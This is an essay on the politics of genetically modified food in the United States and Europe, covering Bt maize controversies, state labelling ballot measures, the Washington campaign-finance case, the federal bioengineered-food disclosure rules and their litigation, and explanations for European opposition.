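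In May 1999 the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University published a study in *Nature*. They fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves, their only food, dusted with pollen from a Bt maize. Other caterpillars got leaves with ordinary maize pollen or none. After four days, 44 percent of the caterpillars given Bt pollen had died, and all the others were alive.

The Cornell team's finding that Bt pollen killed caterpillars was no great surprise, but it did not show how much pollen a wild monarch would eat. The team had matched the dose by eye to what they saw on leaves near maize fields. Researchers from several universities and the USDA then measured pollen and counted caterpillars in the fields. They reported in 2001 that the common types of Bt maize posed a negligible risk to monarch populations. One type, Event 176, had clearly toxic pollen. It was the Swiss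 maize that most of Europe's environment ministers had opposed in 1996, but American farmers had planted little of it and it was already leaving the market.

By then the monarch had become the symbol of the American campaign, and protesters went to demonstrations dressed as butterflies. Herbicide-tolerant crops may have harmed monarchs more than Bt pollen did, because farmers who sprayed whole fields with glyphosate also killed the milkweed in them. Researchers still disagree about how much of the monarch's decline this explains.

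The StarLink affair the next year was a failure of regulation as well as bad publicity. In 1998 the EPA had approved StarLink, a Bt maize from the European company Aventis, for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. Its insect-killing protein, Cry9C, broke down slowly in heat and in simulated stomach acid, as many food allergens do. The approval depended on keeping one variety of maize out of human food in a country whose grain trade mixes harvests from thousands of farms. Aventis was supposed to make sure growers knew about the restriction, but some later said nobody had told them.

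In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups, including Friends of the Earth, paid a laboratory to test maize products from a supermarket near Washington. The laboratory found StarLink DNA in taco shells sold under the Taco Bell brand. Kraft, which marketed the shells, recalled them within days. Food companies then recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a percent of the country's maize land. Aventis gave up its StarLink registration that October, and the EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

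Dozens of people told the FDA that they had fallen ill after eating maize products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 28 whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction and tested blood from 17 of them. None had antibodies to Cry9C. This is reassuring, but the EPA's outside advisers thought the test was not good enough to rule out an allergy.

American farmers increased the share of their maize land planted with GM seed from 25 percent in 2000 to 34 percent in 2002, according to USDA, even though StarLink had looked like a trigger event, an incident that quickly changes public opinion of a technology. An unapproved GM ingredient had reached people's kitchens, and campaigners had discovered it before the government did. The remedy may have helped to contain the damage, because the companies could withdraw a single variety and the government could point to the rule against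 selling it. People who wanted to avoid GM food altogether still had no way to tell which other foods contained it.

### Where American campaigners won

American buyers could shut out a GM crop when they wanted to, as they did with Monsanto's NewLeaf potato. Monsanto began selling it in the mid-1990s, and it made a Bt protein that killed the Colorado potato beetle. At the crop's peak, growers planted about 50,000 acres, roughly 4 percent of the national potato crop. Then McDonald's, which buys an enormous quantity of potatoes, told its suppliers it did not want GM ones. Large processors such as McCain and J. R. Simplot told their growers to stop planting them, and Monsanto withdrew the potato in 2001.

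As with Britain's supermarkets, a few big buyers could switch cheaply, since growers already raised particular potatoes for them under contract. Growers had little reason to resist, because a new insecticide also controlled the beetle. GM soya was much harder to remove because it passed through many intermediaries and ended up as a minor ingredient in other companies' products.

Foreign customers could also keep a GM crop off the market. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after American and Canadian growers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. The United States exports about half its wheat, so even farmers who liked the trait had reason to fear its release.

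Campaigners could not put as much pressure on the companies that used soya oil and maize syrup, so they asked the states to require labels on GM food.

### Proposition 37

California voted in November 2012 on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most food made from GM plants or animals and stopped companies from marketing it as "natural". Supporters said in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* that people have a right to know what they are eating so that they can choose. That argument did not depend on GM food being dangerous, since a person may want to avoid it for religious or environmental reasons, or because she dislikes the companies that sell the seed.

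They also appealed to trust, arguing that companies that believed in their food should not mind saying how they had made it. Some people in the industry had worried that a label would scare buyers away. In 1994 Norman Braksick, president of the seed company Asgrow, told a reporter that a label on GM food might as well carry a skull and crossbones.

Opponents of labelling said it would stigmatise food that science had shown to be safe, as Finz (2012) reported in *Prop. 37*. Governments usually require a label when a fact matters to health, so shoppers might well read a compulsory one as a warning. But American law also makes companies disclose facts that don't suggest danger, such as the country in which fish was caught. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could already buy organic food, but it usually cost more, and the organic label didn't help them find out whether other products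 contained GM ingredients.

The opponents' main argument to voters was that labels would raise a family's grocery bills by hundreds of dollars a year. UC Davis School of Law (2012) examined the most common figure, $400. Printing the labels would cost far less than that, but the estimate assumed that manufacturers would replace their GM ingredients to avoid the label, as most European manufacturers had done. This was less likely in the United States, which had far too little non-GM soya and maize to replace the GM crops.

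The campaign also warned of a new bureaucracy "costing taxpayers millions". The state estimated that regulating the labels would cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million a year. Opponents had better grounds for warning about lawsuits, because private citizens could sue over violations. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2012), California's non-partisan budget adviser, confirmed this. It thought the added cost to the courts was unlikely to be significant, but its estimate did not include what companies would spend on lawyers.

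A further objection was that companies would need special packets for one state. The No campaign complained, in a statement that IVN's *Proposition 37 Requires Genetically Engineered Food Labeling* reprinted, that California would ban tens of thousands of ordinary groceries unless their makers relabelled, repackaged or reformulated them. If 50 states wrote 50 different rules, the cost could be real. This is an argument for one national rule, however, and says nothing about whether that rule should require a label. (AI developers now make the same complaint about state AI laws.)

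Supporters of labelling were not always scrupulous either. *Food Safety News' Why Did Proposition 37 Fail (2012)*, an opinion piece, accuses both sides of campaigning on fear. It says that shortly before the vote, the Yes campaign added claims about tumours and organ damage to its volunteers' phone scripts, where no expert could answer them.

California's Proposition 37 lost by 6,442,370 votes to 6,088,713, or 51.4 percent to 48.6, according to *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling (2012)*, a record in a law school's ballot measure archive. It had been well ahead five weeks earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *California's Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly* attributed the drop to heavy television advertising, for which food and biotechnology companies had raised more than $44 million.

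Opponents raised more than four times as much as supporters, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*. Monsanto gave the most, $8.1 million according to MapLight's *47 Donors of $1 Million or More*, and DuPont gave $5.4 million. The supporters' largest donors also had their own interests. The Organic Consumers Association gave $1.7 million, and Mercola.com Health Resources, which sells alternative health products, gave $1.1 million.

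The advertisements may have decided the result, since the margin was under three points. But support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, because undecided people tend to prefer the existing law. We also can't tell from the opponents' greater funding whether voters found their arguments about cost persuasive or misleading.

### Who paid in Washington State

A year later Washington State voted on a similar measure, Initiative 522. It lost by 51.09 percent to 48.91, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative to the Legislature 522 Concerns labeling of genetically-engineered foods* (2013). A week before election day, the opponents had raised nearly $22 million, according to state disclosure records in Ballotpedia's *The Tuesday Count* (2013). *I-522 final stats*, by PCC Community Markets, a grocer that backed the measure, reports that supporters raised $8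 million from 16,421 donors and that the opposition had 12 donors.

That count of 12 is too low because it treats the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), which gave about half the opponents' money, as a single donor. The GMA's money came from members such as PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General found that the GMA had collected over $14 million from its members for what it called a "Defense of Brands" account, then gave $11 million of it to the campaign in its own name.

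The GMA concealed its contributors on purpose. According to its finance committee's minutes, the account was meant to "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements for contributing members". An executive told colleagues that the fund would "shield individual companies from public disclosure and possible criticism". The GMA said it did this because food companies had faced threats and boycotts after opposing the California measure, according to Shukovsky, in *Grocery Group Hit With Record Fine for Hiding Campaign Donations*.

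Threats are a serious matter, but a boycott is a lawful choice, and the companies were trying to hide their funding of the campaign from customers who might have boycotted them over it. The state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued the GMA in October 2013. The GMA then registered a political committee and named its donors, so voters learned who had paid, but only in the last weeks of the campaign.

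The case outlasted the controversy over labels. In 2016 a trial judge set a penalty of $6 million and tripled it to $18 million because the GMA had broken the law intentionally. An appeals court reversed the tripling in 2018, but Washington's Supreme Court restored it in 2020. In January 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the penalty was not excessive. Chief Justice Steven González wrote that the concealment "struck at the core of open and transparent elections", according to a report that Washington Courts circulated.

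The GMA never paid the full $18 million, though articles about the case often stop at that figure. It dropped its planned appeal to the US Supreme Court and settled for $9 million on 2 March 2022, the date in Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*. It paid $6 million to the state and $3 million to charities that feed people, and apologised to the voters. Ferguson's office still believed this was the largest campaign finance penalty in American history. The association, by then renamed the Consumer Brands Association, said in its *Consumer Brands Statement on Washington State Resolution* that its new managers had inherited the dispute and that the deal saved it millions.

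### Vermont forces a national law

Industry could outspend its opponents in a referendum, but some states passed labelling laws through their legislatures. Connecticut's and Maine's laws would take effect only if other states in the region passed similar ones. Vermont's law, Act 120, had no such condition. Governor Peter Shumlin signed it in May 2014, and it required the words "produced with genetic engineering" on most GM food sold in shops from 1 July 2016. In November 2014, Oregon's voters rejected a labelling measure by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

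The GMA and three other trade associations sued Vermont, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend its labeling law while the case went on. The associations also went to Congress. In July 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from requiring labels. This would have ended the patchwork of state rules the industry had complained about, but it would also have left labeling voluntary nationwide. The Senate blocked a similar bill in March 2016.

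Vermont has a small population, but manufacturers could not easily send separate packaging through warehouses that served several states. In January 2016, Campbell Soup broke with other manufacturers and announced that it would label its products nationwide and support a mandatory federal standard. General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced plans for national labels that spring. The companies mostly added a line of small print and left their recipes alone, which counts against the prediction that labels would force them to switch to expensive new ingredients. However, they had little time to do anything else and knew that Congress might soon override Vermont's law.

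Congress passed a compromise that President Obama signed on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's labelling law took effect. The national law overrode state labelling rules, as food companies wanted, and in exchange they gave up their opposition to any compulsory disclosure. Campaigners got a national requirement, but many of them thought it was worthless in that form.

Their main complaint was that a manufacturer could choose between words, a symbol and an electronic link. With a link, the package needed only a QR code, the instruction "Scan here for more food information" and a telephone number. A shopper would have to scan each product to find out whether it was genetically modified, when a few printed words could have made that clear.

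*Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court opinion on the rules that followed, describes the rest of the bargain. Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt, and meat does not count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate GM feed. Knowingly failing to disclose is illegal, but USDA cannot recall food for lacking the disclosure. The pre-emption clause stops states from requiring labels on "genetically engineered" food, while the federal law requires them only on "bioengineered" food, which USDA reads as a narrower term. States may therefore be unable to require labels on some food that the federal requirement does not cover.

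### What labels did to opinion in Vermont

Vermont's short-lived law gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of labels. In 2018 Jane Kolodinsky of the University of Vermont and Jayson Lusk of Purdue University published a study in *Science Advances* that compared attitudes to GM food in Vermont with those in the rest of the country. More than 7,800 people rated their views on a scale from one to five in surveys taken between 2014 and 2017, some before the labels appeared and some after.

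Kolodinsky and Lusk took the change in opposition in Vermont and subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period, because opinion could have been shifting everywhere. They also adjusted for differences such as age and income. If Vermonters would otherwise have followed the national trend, the labels reduced opposition by about 19 percent. That figure is how far opposition fell on the scale, not the share of Vermonters who changed their minds.

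The result contradicts the fear that shoppers would see any label as a warning of danger. A likely explanation is that people worry less about a risk when they feel able to avoid it, and that a company that discloses something seems to have less to hide. The surveys did not test this directly, and some Vermonters may simply have been pleased to have won after years of arguing about labels.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It rests on one small state, and the Vermont and national answers came from separate surveys. The large manufacturers also put their new labels on packets sold nationwide, so many people in the comparison group had seen them too, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one. More important for the industry, the surveys measured people's opinions rather than their purchases.

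Studies disagree about how much GM content affects what people choose to buy. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* (2019) notes that most research finds people willing to pay significantly less for GM food than for non-GM food. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* (2021), students said which foods they would choose, and neither a "contains GMOs" label nor a "GMO free" label made a significant difference. Even students who thought GM food was dangerous and noticed the label still chose it. The same paper cites an experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues in which a GM label reduced people's intention to buy, more for animal products than for vegetables.

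These findings can all be true. Someone who sees a GM apple next to an ordinary one will often want a discount for the GM apple, and a label makes that comparison possible. The same person may worry less about GM food in general once most of the food she buys carries a label in small print. Shoppers' reactions may also matter less than how food companies expect them to react. Europe's supermarkets stopped selling GM food without waiting to see how most customers would react to a label, while American food companies, which had so much GM maize and soya to use, kept selling it.

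### A label that missed most of the food

USDA had to turn the 2016 law into detailed rules. In 2017, its Agricultural Marketing Service received over 112,000 responses to 30 questions. It published the final rule in December 2018 and made it fully compulsory from January 2022. Three of its choices were challenged in court.

The most important exception was for refined ingredients. The law defines bioengineered food as food that "contains genetic material" altered in the laboratory in ways that breeding or nature could not achieve. USDA decided that a food did not contain such material if ordinary tests could not detect it. Refining removes nearly all DNA from soya oil, beet sugar and maize syrup, the main forms in which Americans eat GM crops. Eichenberger, a fellow at the National Agricultural Law Center, explains that a manufacturer did not have to test each product, because it could rely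 on a refining process already shown to make the DNA undetectable. The EU had made the opposite choice in 2003, when it decided to require labels on ingredients made from GM crops even if no altered DNA could be detected.

USDA also required the word "bioengineered", which few shoppers used. Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* that governments elsewhere usually build their labels from the words "genetic", "modified" and "organism".

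USDA's third choice was to keep the scannable code. Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use one, and USDA concluded from it that they could not adequately do so "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". Because of that finding, the law required the department to provide an additional, comparable option. USDA left the codes unchanged and added a text-message service, in which the shopper sends a word to a number printed on the packet.

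The grocery chain Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety and other retailers and campaign groups sued in July 2020. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined the case on USDA's side. Beet growers had much to lose, since nearly all American beet is GM and their sugar had escaped the label. The Ninth Circuit ruled on 31 October 2025, and a district court carried out the ruling the next summer:

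| What USDA's 2018 rule did | What the Ninth Circuit decided | Position from 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted food in which tests find no altered DNA | Unlawful, because undetectable is not the same as absent | Exemption void |
| Let a scannable code serve as the disclosure | Court must strike it down | A code alone is not enough |
| Let a text-message service serve as the disclosure | Court must strike it down | A text service alone is not enough |
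| Required the word "bioengineered" | Lawful | Unchanged |

On 3 August 2026, the district court set the 2028 date. Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) called the order "a major victory for consumers". Zimmerman's *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (2026) told food companies to expect labels on many more products.

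That may prove premature. The Ninth Circuit rejected the campaigners' argument that USDA must require a label on every refined food made from GM crops. The law also lets USDA decide how much bioengineered material a food may contain before it needs a label, a power USDA had not relied on. If USDA now sets that threshold at the limit of what tests can detect, and gives adequate reasons, it could again exempt most of the same oil and sugar.

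USDA seems to have had this in mind. It told the district court that its own mistake was minor and that it "could adopt the same rule on remand", according to *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline (2026)*, a June alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert says the department did not oppose the 2028 date and planned to finish a new rule by the end of 2026. *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026), from the law firm Haynes Boone, says instead that USDA asked for a delay until 2029 and the judge refused.

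The department has been slow. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*, reported that the department planned to publish its proposal in August. By August 26, it had not sent one to the White House for review, according to Haynes Boone. It had also missed its July target for updating the list of foods that count as bioengineered.

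If USDA has no new rule in place by January 2028, the law's definition will apply with no minimum amount. A sugar company could still argue that its product contains no altered DNA at all, but a test that detects none would no longer be enough to settle the matter.

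## How much of the difference between Europe and America did company conduct cause?

Monsanto sold its GM soybeans without a label in both America and Europe. Americans went on eating them, mostly without knowing it, while European supermarkets took them out of their food. Largely the same companies sold the same two traits in both places, so their conduct alone cannot explain why the results differed so much.

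Company conduct could still have mattered. If Europeans were already uneasy about GM food, an unlabelled shipment might have provoked a backlash there but gone unnoticed in the United States. To judge how much the companies contributed, it helps to know what Europeans thought before the soybeans arrived and how much other causes can explain.

### Opinion before and after the first shipments

In a 1995 consumer survey, 21 percent of Americans considered genetic engineering a "serious health hazard", compared with 85 percent of Swedes, 60 percent of Austrians, 57 percent of Germans and 48 percent of the Dutch. The survey came before the first American GM soybeans reached Europe and before the British government admitted that mad cow disease could threaten people. *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan 2012), a review of the competing explanations, cites a 1994 study that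 had already found that a sizeable majority of Europeans considered agricultural biotechnology harmful.

The gap was much smaller in Britain, at 39 percent, and France, at 38 percent. Fierce disputes over GM food later broke out in both countries, so old attitudes explain Sweden and Austria better than Britain and France.

The best evidence on how opinion changed comes from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. In 1999 it asked 16,082 people whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) sorted the answers into three common patterns. Supporters thought a use was good and not risky. Risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk but wanted to go ahead anyway. Opponents thought it was useless, risky and wrong, and did not want to encourage it.

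Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share opposed to GM food rose from 39 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999. But about half the sample fitted none of them, because they had skipped a question or given an unusual combination of answers. Among everyone interviewed, support fell more than opposition grew. Opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the two groups of supporters together fell from 32 to 21 percent.

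Opinion varied widely between countries. The table groups them by what their environment ministers declared in June 1999, when five governments said they would block new approvals.

| Government's position in June 1999 | Opponents of GM food in 1999, among people who fitted one of the three patterns |
|---|---|
| Would block new approvals | Greece 81%, Luxembourg 70%, Denmark 65%, France 65%, Italy 51% |
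| Promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" | Austria 70%, Sweden 59%, Belgium 53%, Germany 51%, Finland 31%, Spain 30%, Netherlands 25% |
| Signed neither declaration | Britain 53%, Portugal 45%, Ireland 44% |

The simple averages are 66 percent for the governments that vowed to block approvals and 46 and 47 percent for the other two groups. Voters were more hostile in the first group, though a government that attacks GM food may also influence what its voters think. The other two averages are too close for opinion to explain why some of the remaining governments promised caution and some did not.

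Gaskell ranks the 15 countries by overall support for biotechnology. In 1996, Austria, Germany, Sweden and Denmark were the least supportive, and Portugal, Spain and Finland were the most. Most countries had kept roughly the same position by 1999. Greece was the main exception, moving from eleventh least supportive to least supportive, possibly because of an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. Germany became relatively more favourable.

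These figures make it harder to put most of the blame on Monsanto. The company advertised heavily in Britain, where newspapers attacked it constantly, yet British opposition in 1999 equalled the EU average. Opposition was much higher in Austria and Luxembourg, whose governments had banned a Swiss company's maize in 1997.

### Protecting farmers and companies

American officials often suspected that Europe's safety rules were really a way to keep out American crops. Stephan describes one version of this theory, by Graff and colleagues, in which the rules let European companies go on selling conventional pesticides, where they were strong, and gave European farmers some protection from cheaper imports of GM crops.

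The United States supplied 86 percent of Europe's maize imports in 1995 and 12 percent in 1999, largely because American farmers were growing varieties that the EU had not approved. But few Europeans seem to have gained much from the lost trade. Europe already grew nearly all the maize it needed. It produced no more than 12 percent of the soybeans it used, and about 80 percent of its American soybeans went to feed livestock, so blocking those imports would have raised European farmers' costs.

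European farmers and companies also did not behave as the theory predicts. In France, the government and the main farmers' organisations at first saw GM crops as a way to become more competitive. European biotechnology companies had opposed the 1990 law, and the moratorium later left their products without a home market. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003) reported that field trials of GM crops in the EU had fallen by 87 percent since 1998. Joyce Tait, who directed a genomics research centre at Edinburgh University, warned that multinational companies would probably move their research headquarters out of Europe if they saw no market there.

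A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Stephan points out that neither Europe's farmers nor its large biotechnology companies needed GM crops to survive in the short term. They didn't ask for the restrictions, but they could tolerate them. American farmers, by contrast, were planting GM seed on more than half of their soybean land by 2000, and any government that turned against the crops would have had to answer to them.

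### Food, farmland and nature

Stephan favours a cultural explanation. Many Europeans regard farmland as part of the natural landscape, where people and wildlife live side by side, so they see more industrial farming as damage to the countryside. Americans are more likely to see farms as places that produce cheap food, and to look for nature in national parks. Food is also more closely tied to national or regional identity in much of Europe. Italians could object to GM food as un-Italian, whereas even American critics of fast food rarely call it un-American.

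The Eurobarometer found that half of Europeans who supported GM food agreed that it "threatens the natural order", and 57 percent thought it was fundamentally unnatural. Such widespread unease supports the cultural explanation, but the survey also shows that people could find GM food unnatural and still support it.

American and European attitudes to genetically modified food may differ less than sales do. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?*, a study of European attitudes, cites Lusk and Rozan's comparison of American and French consumers. Most Americans accepted moving genes from one plant to another, while most of the French did not. But on the whole, consumers in both countries rejected other kinds of gene transfer. The gene in a Bt crop comes from a bacterium, so many Americans may have been eating food they would have objected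 to if asked.

The cultural explanation fits the evidence better within the United States. In 2012 Stephan singled out Vermont as a place with European-style landscapes and farms, where people identified unusually strongly with local food. Two years later Vermont passed the law that forced Congress to adopt a national label.

Food culture explains differences within Europe less well. Spain and Portugal have strong traditional food cultures, yet they were among the countries most favourable to biotechnology. Stephan admits that nobody has a convincing explanation for this. The British, who eat plenty of processed food, had one of the loudest disputes.

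Culture also doesn't easily explain the timing, because food cultures change slowly and the politics of GM crops changed within months. The Commission was still approving crops in spring 1998, but approvals had stopped by the end of that year. Stephan answers that culture determines which messages people will respond to. European campaigners could use phrases such as "genetic pollution" to appeal to doubts people already had, while American campaigners relied mostly on arguments about health and environmental risk. This reasonably explains why the European campaign could succeed, but not why it succeeded when it did.

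### Trust in regulators

Mad cow disease may explain the timing of the backlash, since the British government's admission about the disease came only months before the first modified soybeans. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises the work of Moore, a public policy scholar who traces much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science caused by events unrelated to genetic engineering.

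Europe had several such events in the 1990s. French officials had allowed haemophiliacs to receive blood contaminated with HIV, and more than 300 died. In 1999 the discovery of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in Belgian food helped bring down the government. American food scares in the same period were smaller and soon forgotten.

People often illustrate the difference in trust by noting that in the late 1990s, 90 percent of Americans believed what USDA said about biotechnology, while 12 percent of Europeans trusted their national regulators. The gap in trust is probably real, but the two figures come from different questions, so they are a poor measure of its size.

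The Eurobarometer gives better evidence that food scares mattered. In 1999, 53 percent of people who fitted one of the three patterns opposed GM food, but only 34 percent opposed GM crops. If they had been worried mainly about the environment, more of them should have opposed the crops than the food. Gaskell suggests that mad cow disease and other scares had made Europeans especially anxious about what they ate, and that they resented unlabelled GM food because it gave them no choice.

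However, Europeans were already more hostile than Americans before the British announcement. The disease also killed hardly anyone outside Britain, but most of the countries most opposed to GM food were elsewhere. Trust may partly result from people's attitudes to GM food, as Stephan argues, because someone who dislikes a technology has a reason to distrust the officials who approve it. Mad cow disease probably turned existing doubts into a political problem, most of all in Britain, where opinion had been closer to America's.

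### Did Europe become stricter about everything?

*The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) treats GM crops as one case of a much wider reversal. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American rules on health, safety and the environment were often stricter than European ones. The United States banned most uses of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, which British authorities allowed after reviewing the same studies. It required catalytic converters in new cars nearly two decades before the EU did. Its drug regulators were so cautious that almost four times as many new medicines reached the market in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s.

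Europe then became the stricter of the two. *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel's summary of his 2012 book in The Regulatory Review, lists stricter European rules on hormones in beef and milk, antibiotics in animal feed, industrial chemicals, cosmetics and hazardous materials in electronics, as well as GM crops.

Vogel gives three causes for the change. Europeans became alarmed about risks more often than Americans did. American politicians stopped cooperating on regulation as Republicans turned against it, while European leaders on both left and right kept supporting strict rules. Finally, American agencies had to justify new rules with demanding risk assessments, because many people thought earlier rules had been needlessly strict. Rules that were too weak had embarrassed European officials, so they gave more weight to the precautionary principle.

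His history is evidence against the idea that Americans are naturally relaxed about new technology. In 1971 Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner after environmental groups warned about noise, pollution and effects on the weather, while Britain and France kept building theirs. According to Stephan, Vogel believes that Americans would also have been less permissive about GM crops if companies had introduced them in the 1970s.

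Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers disputed this kind of generalisation in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (2002). They found that neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more precautionary. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about the risk of spreading mad cow disease through blood, and turned away donors who had spent long periods in Britain. They argued that a government's caution depends more on the particular risk than on whether the government is European or American.

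Both accounts could be right, since Europe may have become stricter on average, or in the most prominent cases, while the United States remained stricter about many individual risks. But if the exceptions are common, a general trend cannot explain why Europe was strict about GM crops. GM crops are also one of Vogel's main examples of the trend, so using the trend to explain them is somewhat circular.

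The dates are also a problem. Vogel put the turning point in the mid-1980s in his 2003 paper and at about 1990 in his later summary. The American government chose to regulate GM crops lightly in 1986, and the EU passed its stricter law in 1990. If the later date is right, both sides had made their basic choices before the reversal was under way.

Countries also differed in how they thought about biotechnology, not only in how strictly they regulated it. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) reports that Americans treated it as a set of products, the British as a process, and Germans as a programme. Britain and Germany differed on what needed regulating even though the same European directive governed both.

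### How opposition spread

Under the EU's voting rules, five governments could block the approval of a GM crop in all 15 countries unless the Commission overrode them. American states had no comparable say in the decisions of federal agencies. If the EU had had American institutions, Greece and Luxembourg might have objected to GM maize without stopping it in Spain.

But the same voting rules had been in force while the EU was approving GM crops, so they cannot explain why France, which had sponsored the Swiss maize in 1996, was among the governments blocking approvals in 1999. Between those years, elections had brought in a new French government that included the Green Party for the first time. The rules also applied only to governments, and supermarkets acted on their own.

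Supermarkets spread opposition in a similar way. Schurman argues that campaigners could easily put pressure on the chains because they were few and large and had their own brands. Stephan adds that Europe's farms, seed companies and grain handlers were small and numerous, which made it easier to keep GM and ordinary crops apart. Among people who fitted one of the three patterns, only 30 percent of Spaniards and 25 percent of Dutch people opposed GM food, but most of the food industry in both countries removed GM ingredients.

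The supermarkets that withdrew GM food to reassure their customers then gave other people a new reason to worry. British chains removed GM ingredients mainly to protect their competitive position and did not say that the food was unsafe, but people in Gaskell's focus groups took the removal as proof that it was. They said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

The news may have worked in much the same way. Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds apart?*, compared surveys from 1996 and 1997 with press coverage and policy in Europe and the United States since 1984. They hypothesised that heavy coverage of a controversy turns people against a technology, even when the articles are not hostile. A reader who has never thought about soya oil, for example, might learn that experts disagree about its safety and decide to avoid it until the question is settled.

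The American experience fits this idea fairly well. According to Stephan, public concern in the United States peaked around 2001 and 2002, during a concerted campaign by activist groups, and then faded. But newspapers also write more about a subject when their readers are already upset about it, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage or the concern came first.

The amount of news coverage does not explain public opposition on its own. When scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, British headlines went within a day from national pride to "Hitler's dream". Two years later, Europeans still opposed cloning animals but moderately supported cloning human cells to treat disease. Despite a great deal of alarming news about cloning, they still considered the purpose of each use.

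### Companies that behaved better, and products people wanted

If Monsanto's conduct had been the main cause, other companies' products should have fared better. The evidence on this is mixed.

Some governments objected to GM crops before they had any quarrel with Monsanto. In 1994 a company applied through Britain to sell a GM oilseed rape, and Denmark and Austria opposed it on the basis of research by their own scientists. The application won a qualified majority in February 1995, but disputes about labelling held up approval until mid-1997. The company did get its approval, though, once it agreed to label the product voluntarily.

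The Swiss maize had no connection with Monsanto, yet most environment ministers spoke against it in June 1996, before American farmers had harvested their first commercial crop of GM soybeans. Good conduct by one company was not enough to protect it. Zeneca labelled its tomato paste clearly, but shops still stopped selling it.

That doesn't clear Monsanto of blame, because a careful company may suffer for what a careless one does. Stephan says this happened to Zeneca, which watched "powerlessly" as Monsanto refused to label its beans. The sales figures don't fully support his account. Shoppers kept buying Zeneca's tomato paste during the row over unlabelled soya, and stopped only after the television programme about Arpad Pusztai's rats. Monsanto's refusal may have made people more willing to believe the programme, but it did not by itself stop them buying the paste.

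Europeans were much less opposed to genetic engineering for medicine than for food. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, 13 percent of people who fitted one of the three patterns opposed putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, while 53 percent opposed GM food. *Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2000) drew the same contrast. A similar contrast remained in 2010. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that 53 percent of Europeans that year expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next twenty years, while Stephan reports that 23 percent viewed GM food positively.

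Several companies, including Novartis and Zeneca's parent company, sold medicines as well as seeds, and Europeans did not turn against genetically engineered drugs because of who made them. In 1999 the largest group, at 47 percent, saw a risk in the drugs but wanted to go ahead anyway. Gaskell concludes that people will tolerate risk if they see a substantial benefit, and that a lack of obvious usefulness was the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, a 2025 review, likewise says that the first GM foods in Europe mostly helped manufacturers.

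Medicines also gave people a choice that soya oil did not. A diabetic knows that she is taking insulin and has usually discussed it with a doctor, but someone eating a biscuit in 1997 had no way of knowing whether it contained GM soya. Because medicines offered a benefit as well as a choice, the surveys cannot show which did more to keep people's support. Monsanto could have offered shoppers the choice in 1996 by separating and labelling its beans, but it could not have made a weedkiller-resistant soybean useful to them.

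### What the companies' conduct changed

Company conduct had a clearer effect on American policy than on European opinion, and people looking for the causes of the European revolt tend to overlook this. Monsanto and the trade associations pressed for a framework based on existing laws, and the FDA's 1992 policy let companies sell most GM food without a label. That helps to explain why most Americans did not know in 1999 that GM food was on sale. Officials also had their own reasons for choosing light rules, so the companies were not solely responsible for them.

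In Europe, company conduct almost certainly affected who got the blame. British newspapers called Monsanto the "Frankenstein food giant" and the "biotech bully boy", although European companies were selling similar crops. Monsanto had shipped its soybeans first, refused to separate them from conventional ones, and then advertised itself across Britain. Those choices made it easy to present GM food as something an American company was forcing on Europe.

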